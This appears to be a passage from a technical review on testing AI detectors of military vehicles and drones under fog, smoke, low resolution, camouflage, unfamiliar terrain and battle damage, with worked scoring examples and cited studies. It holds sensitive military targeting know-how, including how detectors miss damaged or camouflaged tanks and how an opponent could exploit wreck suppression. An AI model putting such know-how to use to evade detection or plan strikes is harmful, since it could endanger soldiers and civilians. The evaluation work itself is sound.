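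Smoke drifts, so one part of a frame can be clear while another is opaque, and the pattern changes within seconds. Black-and-white boards beside the targets are a simple way to measure how much light gets through. If the two halves of a board differ by 150 grey levels in clear air and 30 in smoke, the transmission between that board and the camera is 20%. This works only if the camera's exposure is fixed and its software doesn't stretch the contrast.

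### A separate test for each cause

Each test changes one cause in steps and holds the other two constant:

| Cause | What the tester changes | What stays the same | Severity scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, haze or smoke | Its density | Range, target and cover | Share of contrast left |
| Few pixels | Range in clear air, or image size | Weather, viewing angle and cover | Target size in pixels at the model's input |
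| Partial cover | How much of the target is behind an obstacle | Range and weather | Share of the target hidden |

Plotting recall against severity is much more informative than averaging recall across severities. Suppose model A finds 95%, 94%, 90%, 50% and 10% of targets when 100%, 50%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the contrast remains. Model B finds 80%, 75%, 70%, 62% and 52% at the same levels. Both average 67.8%, but A is better when at least 20% of the contrast remains, and B is better at 10% and 5%. The false-alarm rate belongs on the same plot, measured at the threshold operators will use.

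For the fog test, a fixed camera can film parked vehicles as natural fog thickens or clears. For the pixel test, testers can move the camera back in clear air. At 1 km, a camera with an image 3,840 pixels wide and a 30-degree field of view puts about 50 pixels along the length of a 7 m tank. Resizing the image to 640 pixels wide leaves about eight, or four if the tank is at 2 km. Shrinking close-up images takes less work than moving the camera, but it averages out the camera's noise and leaves out heat shimmer, so the test is likely to overstate the model's accuracy.

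Testers can also separate the effects of fog and pixel count by choosing range and visibility together. A tank at 500 m in 1 km visibility and the same tank at 2 km in 4 km visibility both keep 14% of their contrast, but the tank at 2 km is a quarter as long in the image. Any gap in recall between them comes mainly from the number of pixels. *DSERT RoLL* (2026), a driving dataset, includes clear weather, fog, and light and heavy rain and snow in every distance band up to 70 m, so its users can compare results across weather conditions at the same range.

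Comparing detection scores across weather conditions can mislead when target sizes or locations differ. Van Lier, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Spatio-Temporal Small Object Detection in Real-World Adverse Weather Conditions*, collected real surveillance video with separate subsets for wind, rain and haze. Targets average 12 pixels across in the clear subset and 19 in the haze subset, so the haze targets cover about 2.6 times the area. A model could score higher in haze because the targets are larger. Some of the clear footage also comes from different places. The rain subset has only 235 labelled objects in 79 frames, with rain of about 5 mm an hour, so it can't support a recall curve either.

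Van Lier and colleagues compared an ordinary YOLOv8 with a version that takes three successive greyscale frames in place of the three colour channels. The three-frame version averaged 21 mAP points higher across the subsets. *Exploiting Temporal Context for Tiny Object Detection* (2023), an earlier paper from the same organisation, TNO, reports that combining information from several frames improved detection of moving objects as small as 4 by 4 pixels. The minimum usable target size therefore depends on movement, so testers should measure it separately for parked and moving vehicles.

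For partial cover, a tester can park a vehicle behind a wall or hedge and move it forward until 75%, 50%, 25% and finally none of it is hidden. Walls and vegetation need separate curves. A wall might hide the whole front half of a tank, while a hedge that hides the same area leaves small gaps along its full length. It also matters which half is hidden, since a turret is probably easier to recognise than a stretch of hull. Pasting pictures of branches over clear images produces many matched pairs cheaply, but the pasted edges may look unnatural. (Camouflage also changes the target's resemblance to its background, which makes it a terrain problem as well.)

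Whether a partly hidden target counts as detected can depend on how annotators draw the true box. If a wall hides 60 of a tank's 100 pixels and the true box covers the whole tank, a perfect detection of the visible part has an IoU of 0.4 and counts as a miss at the usual minimum of 0.5. If the true box covers only the visible part, the same detection scores 1.0. When a test doesn't state which rule it used, readers could conclude that a model missed partly hidden tanks when it found them all.

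### Real smoke in A2I2-Haze

Narayanan and colleagues released the A2I2-Haze dataset in 2022. It is still useful because they used real smoke and measured how much light passed through it. They filled an Army test range with fog-oil smoke and filmed civilian vehicles, mannequins and obstacles from a drone and a ground robot. Using 625-nanometre red lasers, they recorded light transmission from 100% down to below 1%. They then matched hazy images with clear images of the same scene, though the drone pairs don't line up pixel by pixel.

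In tests of four detectors that were current at the time, average precision for vehicles at a minimum IoU of 0.5 ranged from 49.9% to 69.3% on the drone images and from 28.7% to 69.3% on the ground images. YOLOX, the weakest detector, often mistook the small contrast boards for vehicles, so some of its false alarms came from the equipment used to measure the smoke.

These scores don't show how much the smoke reduced accuracy, because both test sets contain only hazy images. The paper also doesn't report recall at each smoke level, although the measurements would allow at least a rough curve. Two lasers can't measure how smoke varies across a patchy cloud, as the team acknowledges, and the smoke along a laser beam may differ from the smoke in front of the camera.

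The paper shows that dehazing, which uses software to remove haze from an image before detection, has uneven effects. The paper's own method raised Faster R-CNN's average precision on the drone images from 55.3% to 73.1%, but YOLOX's only from 49.9% to 51.5%. Another method lowered YOLOX's score by 4 points, so making an image clearer to people does not always help a detector.

### Simulated fog and the cost of training on it

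Simulated fog allows a complete severity curve, since software can apply any density to the same clear image. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, added ten levels of fog to visible-light video of small drones filmed from the ground. They trained one YOLOv5m model on clear images and another on an equal mix of clear and foggy ones. The second column below shows the contrast that their fog equation leaves at the centre of the image, assuming they applied it to the full 1,920-pixel frames:

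| Fog level | Contrast left | Clear-trained recall | Clear-trained precision | Fog-trained recall | Fog-trained precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| 1 (lightest) | 11% | 74.5% | 86.6% | 86.2% | 94.2% |
| 3 | 5% | 38.2% | 72.7% | 81.6% | 92.6% |
| 5 | 2% | 18.7% | 32.0% | 76.0% | 90.0% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 4.2% | 18.1% | 65.3% | 80.5% |
| 10 (heaviest) | 0.2% | 1.0% | 8.5% | 25.1% | 51.7% |

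Levy Birkental and colleagues conclude that most of the loss happens in light to moderate fog. But their lightest fog level is already quite heavy if it leaves 11% of the contrast, which is about what remains at a range of 1 km when visibility is 1.8 km. The test has no level between 11% and 100% contrast, so it can't show where the model starts to fail there.

The fog also doesn't depend on real distance. It is thickest at the centre of the image and disappears towards the corners, while the drones are mostly near the centre because operators kept the camera pointed at them. When the team spread the fog evenly, using its average depth, the clear-trained model's mAP@0.5:0.95 at the heaviest level was 11.4% instead of 2.2%. Accuracy declined in a similar pattern as the fog level increased, but the levels don't correspond to specific weather conditions.

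Between fog levels 3 and 4, the clear-trained model's precision drops from 73% to 34% while its recall barely changes, probably because YOLOv5's standard scoring program uses whichever confidence threshold gives the highest F1 on each test set. At the threshold chosen for clear weather, operators would probably see fewer false boxes in fog than the table shows, but also find fewer drones.

Fog training lowered mAP@0.5:0.95 in clear sky from 56.7% to 51.5%, a relative loss of 9.1%. For targets less than 50 pixels across, the score fell from 52.8% to 44.8%, a relative loss of about 15%. Much of the drop seems to come from looser bounding boxes, because mAP@0.5 fell only from 95.6% to 93.8%. The loss matters little if the system only has to alert an operator, but more if it needs an exact position.

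Whether fog training is worthwhile depends on how common and how thick the fog is. It lowers recall by 2.3 points in clear sky and raises it by 11.7 points at the lightest fog level. If all fog were that light, the fog-trained model would find more drones overall once more than about 16% of them appeared in fog. If all fog were at level 3, that threshold would be about 5%. A force could also keep both models and switch between them using a visibility sensor.

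Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) cover more of the lighter range in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*. They estimated each scene's depth from a single image and used five fog densities, which leave between 67% and 3% of the contrast at the farthest points. Three sizes of YOLO11, trained on clear images, lost much more recall than precision as the fog thickened. Training on foggy images gave the most consistent improvement. Dehazing helped the models trained on clear images but added little for those trained on foggy ones.

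They scored tracking as 1 minus the ratio of misses, false alarms and identity errors to true objects. With the smallest detector trained on clear images, the ByteTrack tracker scored 1.00 on one clear video, 0.27 on the same video in medium fog, and 0.99 after dehazing. In the heaviest fog, dehazing raised the score only from 0 to 0.28. With a medium-sized detector trained half on foggy images, dehazing the heaviest fog lowered the score from 0.58 to 0.11. These results come from a single video, but they are a good reason to test dehazing and detection together.

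Values of β from different studies can't be compared directly. Pouladi and colleagues use 0.4 to 3.6 with relative depth, while a driving dataset they cite uses 0.005 to 0.02 with depth in metres. The share of contrast left at the target would be a better common scale.

Both studies simulate fog over civilian images of drones, so neither measures how well a model finds a military vehicle in real fog. The formula multiplies both the contrast and the noise in the original image by *t*. Real fog weakens the signal but not the camera's noise, so faint targets may be easier to find in simulated fog. The fog-trained model's 76% recall at 2% contrast may therefore be higher than it would be in real fog.

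### Short-wave infrared in real fog and rain

The trials that Mehra, Riffard and colleagues published in 2025 as *Would SWIR modality help for detection and segmentation in harsh weather conditions?* used real water droplets in a French test chamber. Three cameras filmed one car and one person while the fog thickened and cleared, and again in increasing rain. YOLOv8, which had learned from visible images, had these recalls:

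| Camera | Clear | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 100% | 100% | 59.2% |
| Short-wave, quantum-dot sensor | 100% | 97.6% | 58.1% |
| Short-wave, indium gallium arsenide sensor | 98.1% | 76.8% | 63.2% |

On these figures, short-wave infrared offers little or no advantage in fog and does worse in rain. Mehra and colleagues note that the averages cover whole sequences, including many frames with good visibility. As the fog thickened, the outlines around detected objects stayed accurate for longer in the short-wave images. The chamber recorded visibility for each frame, so calculating recall for each visibility band would test this more directly.

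The comparison also slightly favours short-wave infrared, because the researchers stretched the contrast of those images but not of the visible ones. Without this step, the indium gallium arsenide camera's recall in fog was 44.8%, well below the visible camera's. All 87 fog frames show the same two objects in the same place, so the differences between cameras may not hold in other scenes.

Rainfall in millimetres per hour can be a poor measure of severity. Partway through the rain trial, the chamber switched to larger but sparser drops, and both visibility and detection scores improved even though the rainfall rate was still rising. Testers should therefore record visibility and drop size as well as the rate. In an earlier study cited by Levy Birkental and colleagues, simulated torrential rain cut YOLOv5m's mAP@0.5 for drones from 95.6% to 47.9%, but that result depends on how closely the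 simulated streaks resemble real rain.

Evidence on falling snow is weaker still. *SimD3* (2026), a synthetic dataset of drones, reports a notable drop in performance in simulated fog and snow but gives no figures. *Descriptor LYNRED Mobility Dataset Multimodal Detection Subset LYNRED MDS* (2026) notes that existing thermal-camera datasets rarely include extreme weather. A test of falling snow should compare clips from before and during a snowfall over ground already white, so the background stays the same.

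### Targets that annotators cannot see

Fog causes the same labelling problem as thermal crossover: annotators overlook vehicles that they can't see, so measured recall is too high exactly where visibility is worst. Suppose 200 vehicles are in view at each of three visibility levels:

| Visibility | Real targets | Labelled | Found by the model | Measured recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
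| Over 5 km | 200 | 200 | 190 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 to 2 km | 200 | 150 | 120 | 80% | 60% |
| Under 1 km | 200 | 50 | 40 | 80% | 20% |

By the measured figures, the model performs as well in dense fog as in moderate fog, but its true recall in dense fog is only a third as high. Missing labels can also lower a better model's score, because vehicles that it finds but the annotators missed count as false alarms. Annotators can also miss small targets in clear air. Van Lier and colleagues chose not to train on VIRAT, a public surveillance dataset, because its annotators had left some of the smallest objects unlabelled.

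Position logs from GPS trackers solve most of this problem, as they do for thermal crossover. Software combines the logs with the camera's position and direction to calculate where each vehicle should appear in the frame. Narayanan and colleagues did something similar for their ground robot because people struggled to draw boxes in the smoke. They projected each object's known 3D position into the image, then corrected the boxes by hand.

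GPS errors can be large compared with a distant target. With the camera described earlier, a 3 m error moves the labelled box about 21 pixels at a range of 1 km. For a tank 50 pixels long, that lowers the IoU of a perfect detection to 0.41, so it would count as a miss. Testers can use more accurate positioning, correct the boxes against a clear image or accept a lower minimum IoU.

A clear paired view is easier to get when the vehicles and camera don't move, because annotators can label the scene before the fog arrives and copy the boxes to every later frame. In the chamber trials, the car and the person have labels in all 87 fog frames, including the densest. Images with simulated fog also keep their labels, because the boxes come from the original clear image.

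If the labels cover every real target, they will include some that are impossible to find in the image, such as a truck entirely behind a wall or a tank with 0.04% of its contrast left. Leaving these out would make the sensor look better than it is, but missing them doesn't reflect a flaw in the model. Testers can report recall both for all real targets and for only those that leave a measurable trace in the image. A commander needs the first figure to know how many vehicles may go unseen, and a developer needs the second to know how many a better model could find.

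## Terrain and background

Terrain can cause two kinds of failure. In the first, the target blends into the ground through camouflage, shadow, snow cover or clutter, so the model misses it and recall falls. In the second, the model has learned the background as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but isn't part of the target. It then misses plainly visible vehicles in unfamiliar places, or raises alarms in familiar places that are empty. A different sensor may reveal a camouflaged tank, but correcting a shortcut calls for more varied training images.

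### Targets that blend into the ground

How well a target stands out depends on its contrast with the ground and on how much the ground varies. The signal-to-clutter ratio is the brightness difference between target and ground divided by the standard deviation of the ground's brightness. If a tank differs from its surroundings by 20 grey levels, the ratio is 4 on smooth sand with a standard deviation of 5, but only 0.8 among rubble with a standard deviation of 25. Testers can use this ratio as a severity scale, although it doesn't account for shape or texture.

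Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, measured how camouflage affects a detector trained on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. Camouflaged photographs were available for seven of the types. The team also tried adding edited training images, with either black bars across the picture or camouflage drawn in by an image-editing model called Qwen. The scores are mAP@0.5:0.95:

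| Training images | No camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncamouflaged only | 86.6% | 54.1% | 60.4% | 75.4% |
| With black bars added | 87.5% | 58.6% | 68.5% | 71.2% |
| With Qwen camouflage added | 87.7% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 70.9% |

Black bars raised the score across all the camouflaged images from 56.8% to 62.6%, and Qwen's camouflage raised it to 69.9%. Nearly half of the gain therefore seems to come from training on partly hidden vehicles, even when the cover is unrealistic. But Qwen drew multispectral covers, which are meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, poorly until the team adapted it with 14 example pairs. After that, the best score was 79.8%.

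These losses come mostly from misidentifying the type of vehicle. The photographs are close-ups taken from the ground, and Stein and colleagues say that the vehicles generally remain clearly visible. The drop would probably be much smaller with a single "vehicle" class. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether a drone would detect a netted tank from 2 km away. The photographs also aren't matched pairs, so differences in distance or viewing angle may account for part of the drop.

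*Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) presents a dataset better suited to studying the ground. It has 3,726 samples of five kinds of camouflaged vehicle, including metal and plastic tanks, in scenes with widely varying background texture and lighting. After checking that no scene appears in both the training and test images, a tester could calculate recall for each band of signal-to-clutter ratio.

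### Snow on the ground

Snow-covered ground can cause either failure. A tank that is painted white or covered in fresh snow blends in, and a drone overhead records mainly the upper surfaces, where snow settles. A dark green tank has more contrast on snow than on grass. If a model misses the green tank more often on snow than on grass, blending can't be the reason. The model may have learned to associate vehicles with other ground, or the camera may have shortened its exposure so much that the tank appeared as a black shape without detail.

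Testers can separate these causes by filming green and white vehicles on both grass and snow, with the exposure set for the vehicle. Either cause could have contributed to Project Maven's poor result in snow. *MSVCOD* (2025), a video dataset of camouflaged objects, including tanks, sorts its clips by scene, such as snowfield, desert and jungle. It could help measure blending, but its targets are camouflaged, so it is less useful for finding models that miss obvious vehicles on snow.

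### When the ground gives the answer away

Suppose every tank in a dataset stands in desert and every truck is on a road:

| | Desert | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 500 | 0 |
| Trucks | 0 | 500 |

If a test set shows tanks only on sand and trucks only on asphalt, it can't distinguish a model that classifies vehicles by shape from one that detects anything resembling a vehicle and labels it by the ground beneath it. When both models produce the same boxes with the same labels and confidence, they get identical recall, precision, mAP and calibration, as well as any other score computed from their outputs on these images. Adding 10,000 more images of tanks on sand and trucks on asphalt wouldn't separate the two models, and neither would holding out whole clips.

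Only the two empty cells, tanks on roads and trucks in desert, can distinguish the models. The shape-based model would still be right on these images, while the ground-based model would be wrong every time. The ground-based model's overall accuracy would still be 98% if 10 of the 500 tanks were on roads and 10 of the 500 trucks were in desert, so testers need to report accuracy for each cell separately.

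Detectors are less likely than models that classify whole images to learn sand alone as a sign of a tank. A desert image with one tank also contains large areas of empty sand, which training treats as background. A detector is more likely to learn that a dark, blocky object on sand is a tank. It would then raise false alarms on desert rocks but might ignore similar rocks beside a road.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) built a larger version of this table from synthetic images, with four types of civilian vehicle in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. Most standard methods for preventing shortcuts failed almost completely. A method given the exact outline of each vehicle did well, as did the paper's own method, which finds the vehicle automatically and changes its background.

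Military datasets may be especially prone to the problem. *Beyond Benchmarks* notes that its images of military vehicles have less varied surroundings than its images of dog breeds, which are widely available online.

### The legend of the tank detector

In a famous story about shortcuts, the US Army supposedly trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. In one common version, researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of empty forest. The network then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers discovered that they had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

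*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects dozens of retellings, concludes that the experiment probably never happened. No version traces back to a report of it, and the details conflict. In some versions, the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty forest under cloud. In the version told by Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer, the photos differed because of how two rolls of film had been developed. One person recalled hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of a neural network.

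The documented parts are much less dramatic:

- In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at the company Philco-Ford worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs for the Army. Kanal and Neal Randall published a paper in 1964, and Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Neither account mentions a failure.
- The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in 2013 that he had attended a talk on such a network about fifty years earlier. He had suggested to the speaker that it was only separating bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't claim that anyone had confirmed this.
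- A 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus gives the full story but introduces it as a "legend", as *Detecting Tanks*, another attempt to find the source, shows. Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year left that word out.

The essay suggests that Fredkin's question was about Kanal and Randall's work and became an anecdote as people repeated it. That is plausible but unproven. An earlier report from the same project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness, which would have made the supposed mistake difficult to make.

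The essay also argues that modern networks are unlikely to make this mistake, because developers standardise brightness, vary the training images and start from networks trained on millions of photographs. The argument is good for brightness but weaker for terrain, because correcting brightness does not remove the ground's texture. In Shaya's radar experiments, a network that was first trained on a large photograph collection, and then saw only contrast-adjusted images, could still identify most vehicles from the surrounding ground.

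### New locations in the camera-trap study

Camera traps are fixed cameras that take pictures when an animal triggers them, so the background at each location hardly changes. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used this to test recognition in new places. They took 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, trained on ten locations and tested on nine others. For comparison, they also tested on images from the ten training locations, taken on different days:

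| Task | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the animal from the whole image (accuracy) | 80.9% | 59.0% |
| Naming the animal from a cropped image (accuracy) | 91.9% | 80.4% |
| Detection (mAP@0.5) | 77.1% | 70.2% |

Cropping out most of the background halved the loss in points, but the error rate still more than doubled. Detection suffered least, and the gap shrank to less than 1 point when the researchers used the most confident detection from each short burst of images. But at 95% recall, precision was only about 1%, so finding nearly every animal would have produced far more false alarms than correct detections.

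Adding more images from the same locations improved accuracy only slightly. Training on a quarter, half or all of the images from each location gave accuracies of 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4% on cropped images from new locations. This suggests that a military developer would gain more from filming at a new site than from filming for another month at the same range.

The locations in the study differed in more than background. Some had different cameras, and some used infrared at night while others used a white flash. The study is now old, but researchers still use its data. *WildIng* (2026) combines them with images from the African savanna to study recognition across regions. The savanna images are crops of animals that another detector had already found with a confidence above 0.7, so researchers can't use them to measure how many animals a detector would miss.

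*Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) suggests keeping a general animal detector and retraining only the species classifier on a small set of local images. An equivalent military system would keep its vehicle detector and retrain the classifier that distinguishes a T-72 from a truck.

### Background reliance in radar images

Radar researchers have studied background shortcuts in military data for more than twenty years. According to Shaya's review, Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several programs scored well on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of vehicles, because the same ground appeared in the training and test images. Belloni and colleagues later tested a trained network that scored 98%. Its accuracy fell to 33% when they hid the ground in the test images and to 27% when they hid the vehicle. The network may have depended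 on both, but it also had not been trained on partly blank images, which could explain much of either drop.

Shaya avoided this problem by training a separate network for each kind of input. On *ATRNet-STAR*, the newer radar set with 40 types of civilian vehicle, the networks learned from two simple scenes and then met three new ones, a factory, a town and woodland:

| What the network sees | Accuracy on training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
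|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Everything outside the square | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Guessing would give 2.5% accuracy. The ground is very informative in familiar scenes but nearly useless in new ones, where hiding it raises accuracy by 8 points. Reliance on the background explains only part of the drop, because the network that saw only the square still lost 64 points. Some of that loss may come from ground inside the square. The square is 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's box is 45, so about two thirds of the square is typically not vehicle.

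Training on more radar images didn't remove the shortcut. SARATR-X, which was trained on about 180,000, matched the photograph-trained network on whole MSTAR images. With the vehicle hidden, it scored 79.2%, about 6 points higher than the other network. These scores measure how much each network can learn from the ground, not how much it uses the ground when the vehicle is visible.

*Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports that a network trained only on the vehicles recognised them significantly better than one trained on whole images. Shaya found no such gain on the standard MSTAR test, where the scores were 98.5% and 99.1%. This would be expected if networks can use the background to score well on that test. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) concludes that MSTAR's matching backgrounds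 normally hide how far networks have overfitted to the ground. All these radar studies use small images of single vehicles, so they test recognition, not detection.

### Four tests for terrain

| Test | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out a whole terrain | Recall falls on ground the model hasn't seen | That the background caused the fall |
| Run the model on empty scenes | The terrain or objects in it set off false alarms | Anything about missed targets |
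| Remove the target from the image | The surroundings are enough to keep a detection | That the surroundings have no influence |
| Put the same target on different backgrounds | The background changes the result | Whether blending or a shortcut is to blame |

Measuring how much unfamiliar terrain lowers a model's detection rate requires two training runs, one with that terrain and one without it. Suppose a model trained on forest, farmland, town and desert finds 92% of targets in the first three and 85% in desert. A second model, trained on the same number of images but none from desert, finds 60% in desert. Unfamiliarity then accounts for about 25 points of the gap between 92% and 60%, and the other 7 are probably because desert is harder even for a model that has seen it. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon et al., 2025) lists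 other things that change between regions, including vehicle types, road layouts, lighting, resolution and camera angle. Testers should keep as many of these as they can the same across terrains.

**Empty scenes** should come from the same sites as the images with targets, ideally filmed just before the vehicles arrive. Even a model that does well needs a large sample. If it raises no alarms in 300 independent empty images, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, or 36 false alarms an hour at one frame per second. Public data can help with early checks. COD10K, a camouflage dataset described in *Modality-Specific Hierarchical Enhancement for RGB-D Camouflaged Object Detection* (2026), includes 3,000 background images. Testers should also look at where the false boxes fall. Boxes around tank-shaped rocks suggest that the model is mistaking clutter for targets, while boxes on plain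 sand suggest that it has learned a shortcut, such as associating sand with vehicles.

**Removing the target** means filling its place with matching ground and running the model again. If a "tank" box remains, the surroundings alone were enough to produce it. The tester has to remove the shadow and fresh tracks too, because they also reveal the vehicle. In one radar study that Shaya cites, a network given only the shadows identified 77% of the vehicles. If the box disappears, the model may still depend on the background, because it may detect a tank only when the tank is on sand.

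Changing the background tests whether a model depends on familiar terrain. In the most convincing version, testers drive a real vehicle to each terrain and film it from the same height and angle in similar light. They should also record the signal-to-clutter ratio at each site. A miss at a low ratio probably means the vehicle blended into the background, while repeated misses at a high ratio suggest that the model relies on familiar terrain.

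### Cut-and-paste artefacts

Moving a real tank between deserts and forests is expensive, so testers often edit images instead. But editing leaves traces that the model may react to. A pasted tank may have a hard outline, the wrong shadow or less noise than the ground around it, and a filled-in patch may be unnaturally smooth. Stein and colleagues had to discard edited images in which the software had enlarged or removed a gun barrel, and blurring the edited images brought no consistent improvement.

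A control can measure this effect. Suppose a model finds 95% of tanks in the original desert images, 83% after a tester pastes them into other desert images, and 60% after the tester pastes them into forest. Pasting accounts for about 12 points of the drop and the change of terrain for about 23. A similar control works for removal. If the model still draws boxes on 40 of 200 patches where a tester has erased a tank, and on 10 of 200 always-empty patches edited with the same software, the surroundings explain about 30 of the 40.

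Shaya used a similar control for blanked-out vehicles. A network given only the position of the blank square scored 5.2% on *ATRNet-STAR*'s random split, compared with 63.3% for one also given the surrounding ground. The square's position therefore revealed very little about the type of vehicle.

A model can also learn to use artefacts as shortcuts if they appear in its training images. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, suggest this is one reason adding a few real images to synthetic training data often helps so much. As with infrared images translated from visible ones, a model trained on pasted vehicles needs to be tested on real images, or at least on images made with different editing software.

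### The British mine-detection trial

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) deliberately used varied terrain in a trial for the British Army, described in the UK government announcement *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel*. The team placed dozens of replica mines and other munitions at a base in Essex. Over several weeks, small drones sent sensor data to soldiers, who used AI tools to locate and identify the objects. According to the announcement, the trial also showed that the team could quickly retrain the models for new threats and different environments.

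The announcement gives no detection rate, false-alarm count or results by terrain. It doesn't list the terrains either, so readers can't tell whether they differed as much as sand and forest or only as much as short and long grass. Even full results would have left wide uncertainty about each terrain. If there were 60 replicas spread evenly over five terrains, each terrain would have 12, and finding all 12 would give a 95% Wilson interval of 76% to 100% for the detection rate.

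The retraining claim is the most relevant to shortcuts, because retraining on local images is a practical remedy when a model fails on new terrain. To judge how well it worked, readers would need the model's scores on the new terrain before and after retraining, its later score on the old terrain, and the number of local images used.

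## Damaged and destroyed targets

A detection model should report some damaged tanks and ignore others. A tank with a broken track can't drive, but its crew may still be able to fire the gun, so an operator needs to know about it. A burnt-out hull of the same type is scrap, and a box around it may be a false alarm. Testers therefore have to decide which damaged vehicles count as targets before they can calculate recall or precision.

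### How the labelling rule changes the score

Suppose a test set contains 80 working tanks and 20 wrecks, and model A draws a box marked "tank" around all 100. Its scores depend on how the testers treat the wrecks:

| Rule | Correct detections | Recall | Precision | Wrecks that raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrecks count as tanks | 100 | 100% | 100% | None, by definition |
| Wrecks count as background | 80 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
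| The scorer ignores wrecks | 80 | 100% | 100% | Not counted |

Whether model B scores better than model A depends entirely on how wrecks are labelled. Model B finds 76 of the working tanks and flags only 2 wrecks. If wrecks count as tanks, its recall is 78% and it looks much worse than model A. If they count as background, its recall is 95% and its precision 97%, for an F1 score of 0.96 against model A's 0.89.

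When wrecks count as background, precision also depends on the number of wrecks. With 20 working tanks and 80 wrecks, model A's precision would be 20%. Wrecks pile up along a front line that hardly moves, so a model's precision could fall every month even if the model stayed the same.

Annotators should therefore give each vehicle a class, such as "tank", and a separate state: intact, damaged, destroyed or abandoned. Testers can then apply any of the three rules to the same annotations and calculate recall for damaged vehicles alone. Public military datasets often have only the class. *A Multi-Class UAV Military Object Detection Dataset* (Shatnawi, 2026) includes 4,990 labelled tanks, but its four classes are tank, drone, soldier and people. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) presents 18,421 frames of drone video from Telegram, X and YouTube,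 with three classes based on armour and role. Such footage may well include wrecks, but the class labels can't show how many.

Some datasets include the target's state in the class instead. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) lists "Damaged Building" as a class in xView, a set of satellite images. If a military dataset had a "destroyed tank" class, a well-placed box with the wrong state would count as two errors, like any other wrong class. With separate labels for target type and state, the tester can count the detection as right and the state as wrong.

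"Abandoned" is an awkward state because it describes what the crew did. An abandoned tank can look exactly like a parked one and may or may not be damaged. A more careful scheme would record physical damage in one field and whether the vehicle is in use in another, with "unknown" as an option in both.

### What damage changes in an image

Losing parts changes a vehicle's outline. Without its turret, a tank is a low box with a round hole in the top, and a model trained to detect tanks by their turret and gun may not recognise it. Deformation leaves the remaining parts in positions not found on an intact vehicle, such as a barrel bent to the ground. Fire burns off paint and markings, blackens the hull and often the ground around it, and leaves bare steel that soon rusts.

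Debris can make it unclear where the target ends. Suppose a tank's hull measures 70 by 35 pixels, and a box around the hull and the turret lying nearby measures 120 by 50. If annotators drew the larger box, a detection that fits the hull exactly has an IoU of 2,450 / 6,000, or 0.41, and counts as a miss at the usual threshold of 0.5. The labelling guide needs to state whether the box should include detached parts.

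In thermal images, a burning vehicle is far hotter than one with its engine running, but the heat doesn't last. If a hull is 400 °C warmer than the ground when the fire goes out, and the difference halves every two hours, the hull is about 6 °C warmer after 12 hours and only 0.1 °C warmer after 24. At some point on the first day, the wreck is about as warm as a recently driven vehicle, although the heat probably spreads more evenly over the hull. After that, its contrast with the ground depends on sun and weather, as for any parked vehicle. Testers should record the time since the fire as well as the vehicle's state.

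### Missed vehicles and flagged wrecks

A model that depends on an intact outline may miss a damaged tank that can still fire, and troops who trust the model could walk into the tank's line of fire. A model that responds to anything shaped like a tank will flag wrecks. Those alerts take up an operator's time and may lead to a wasted drone or shell. A strike on a wreck could also kill civilians or medics nearby.

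Training a model to ignore wrecks can make it miss damaged tanks that still work. Suppose 10 of the 80 working tanks in the example are damaged, and the developers retrain model A to ignore wrecks. It then flags only 2 of the 20 wrecks, but misses 4 of the 70 intact tanks and 8 of the 10 damaged ones. Precision rises from 80% to 97%, and overall recall falls to 85%, which hides a drop to 20% for damaged working tanks. The retraining avoids 18 false alarms and adds 12 misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a false alarm, which seems unlikely for tanks that can still fire.

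Software could instead record where the wrecks are. Once an operator has marked one, the system can suppress later alerts at that position without making the model less sensitive to damaged tanks. An opponent could exploit this by parking a working tank next to the wreck.

### How Oryx assigns states from photographs

Oryx is an open-source intelligence project, meaning that it works from public photographs and videos. Its list of Russian equipment losses in Ukraine, by Janovsky, Naalsio and colleagues (2022), includes only losses with visual evidence. In June 2026 it had 4,407 tanks:

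| State | Tanks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 3,310 | 75% |
| Damaged | 164 | 4% |
| Abandoned | 395 | 9% |
| Captured | 538 | 12% |

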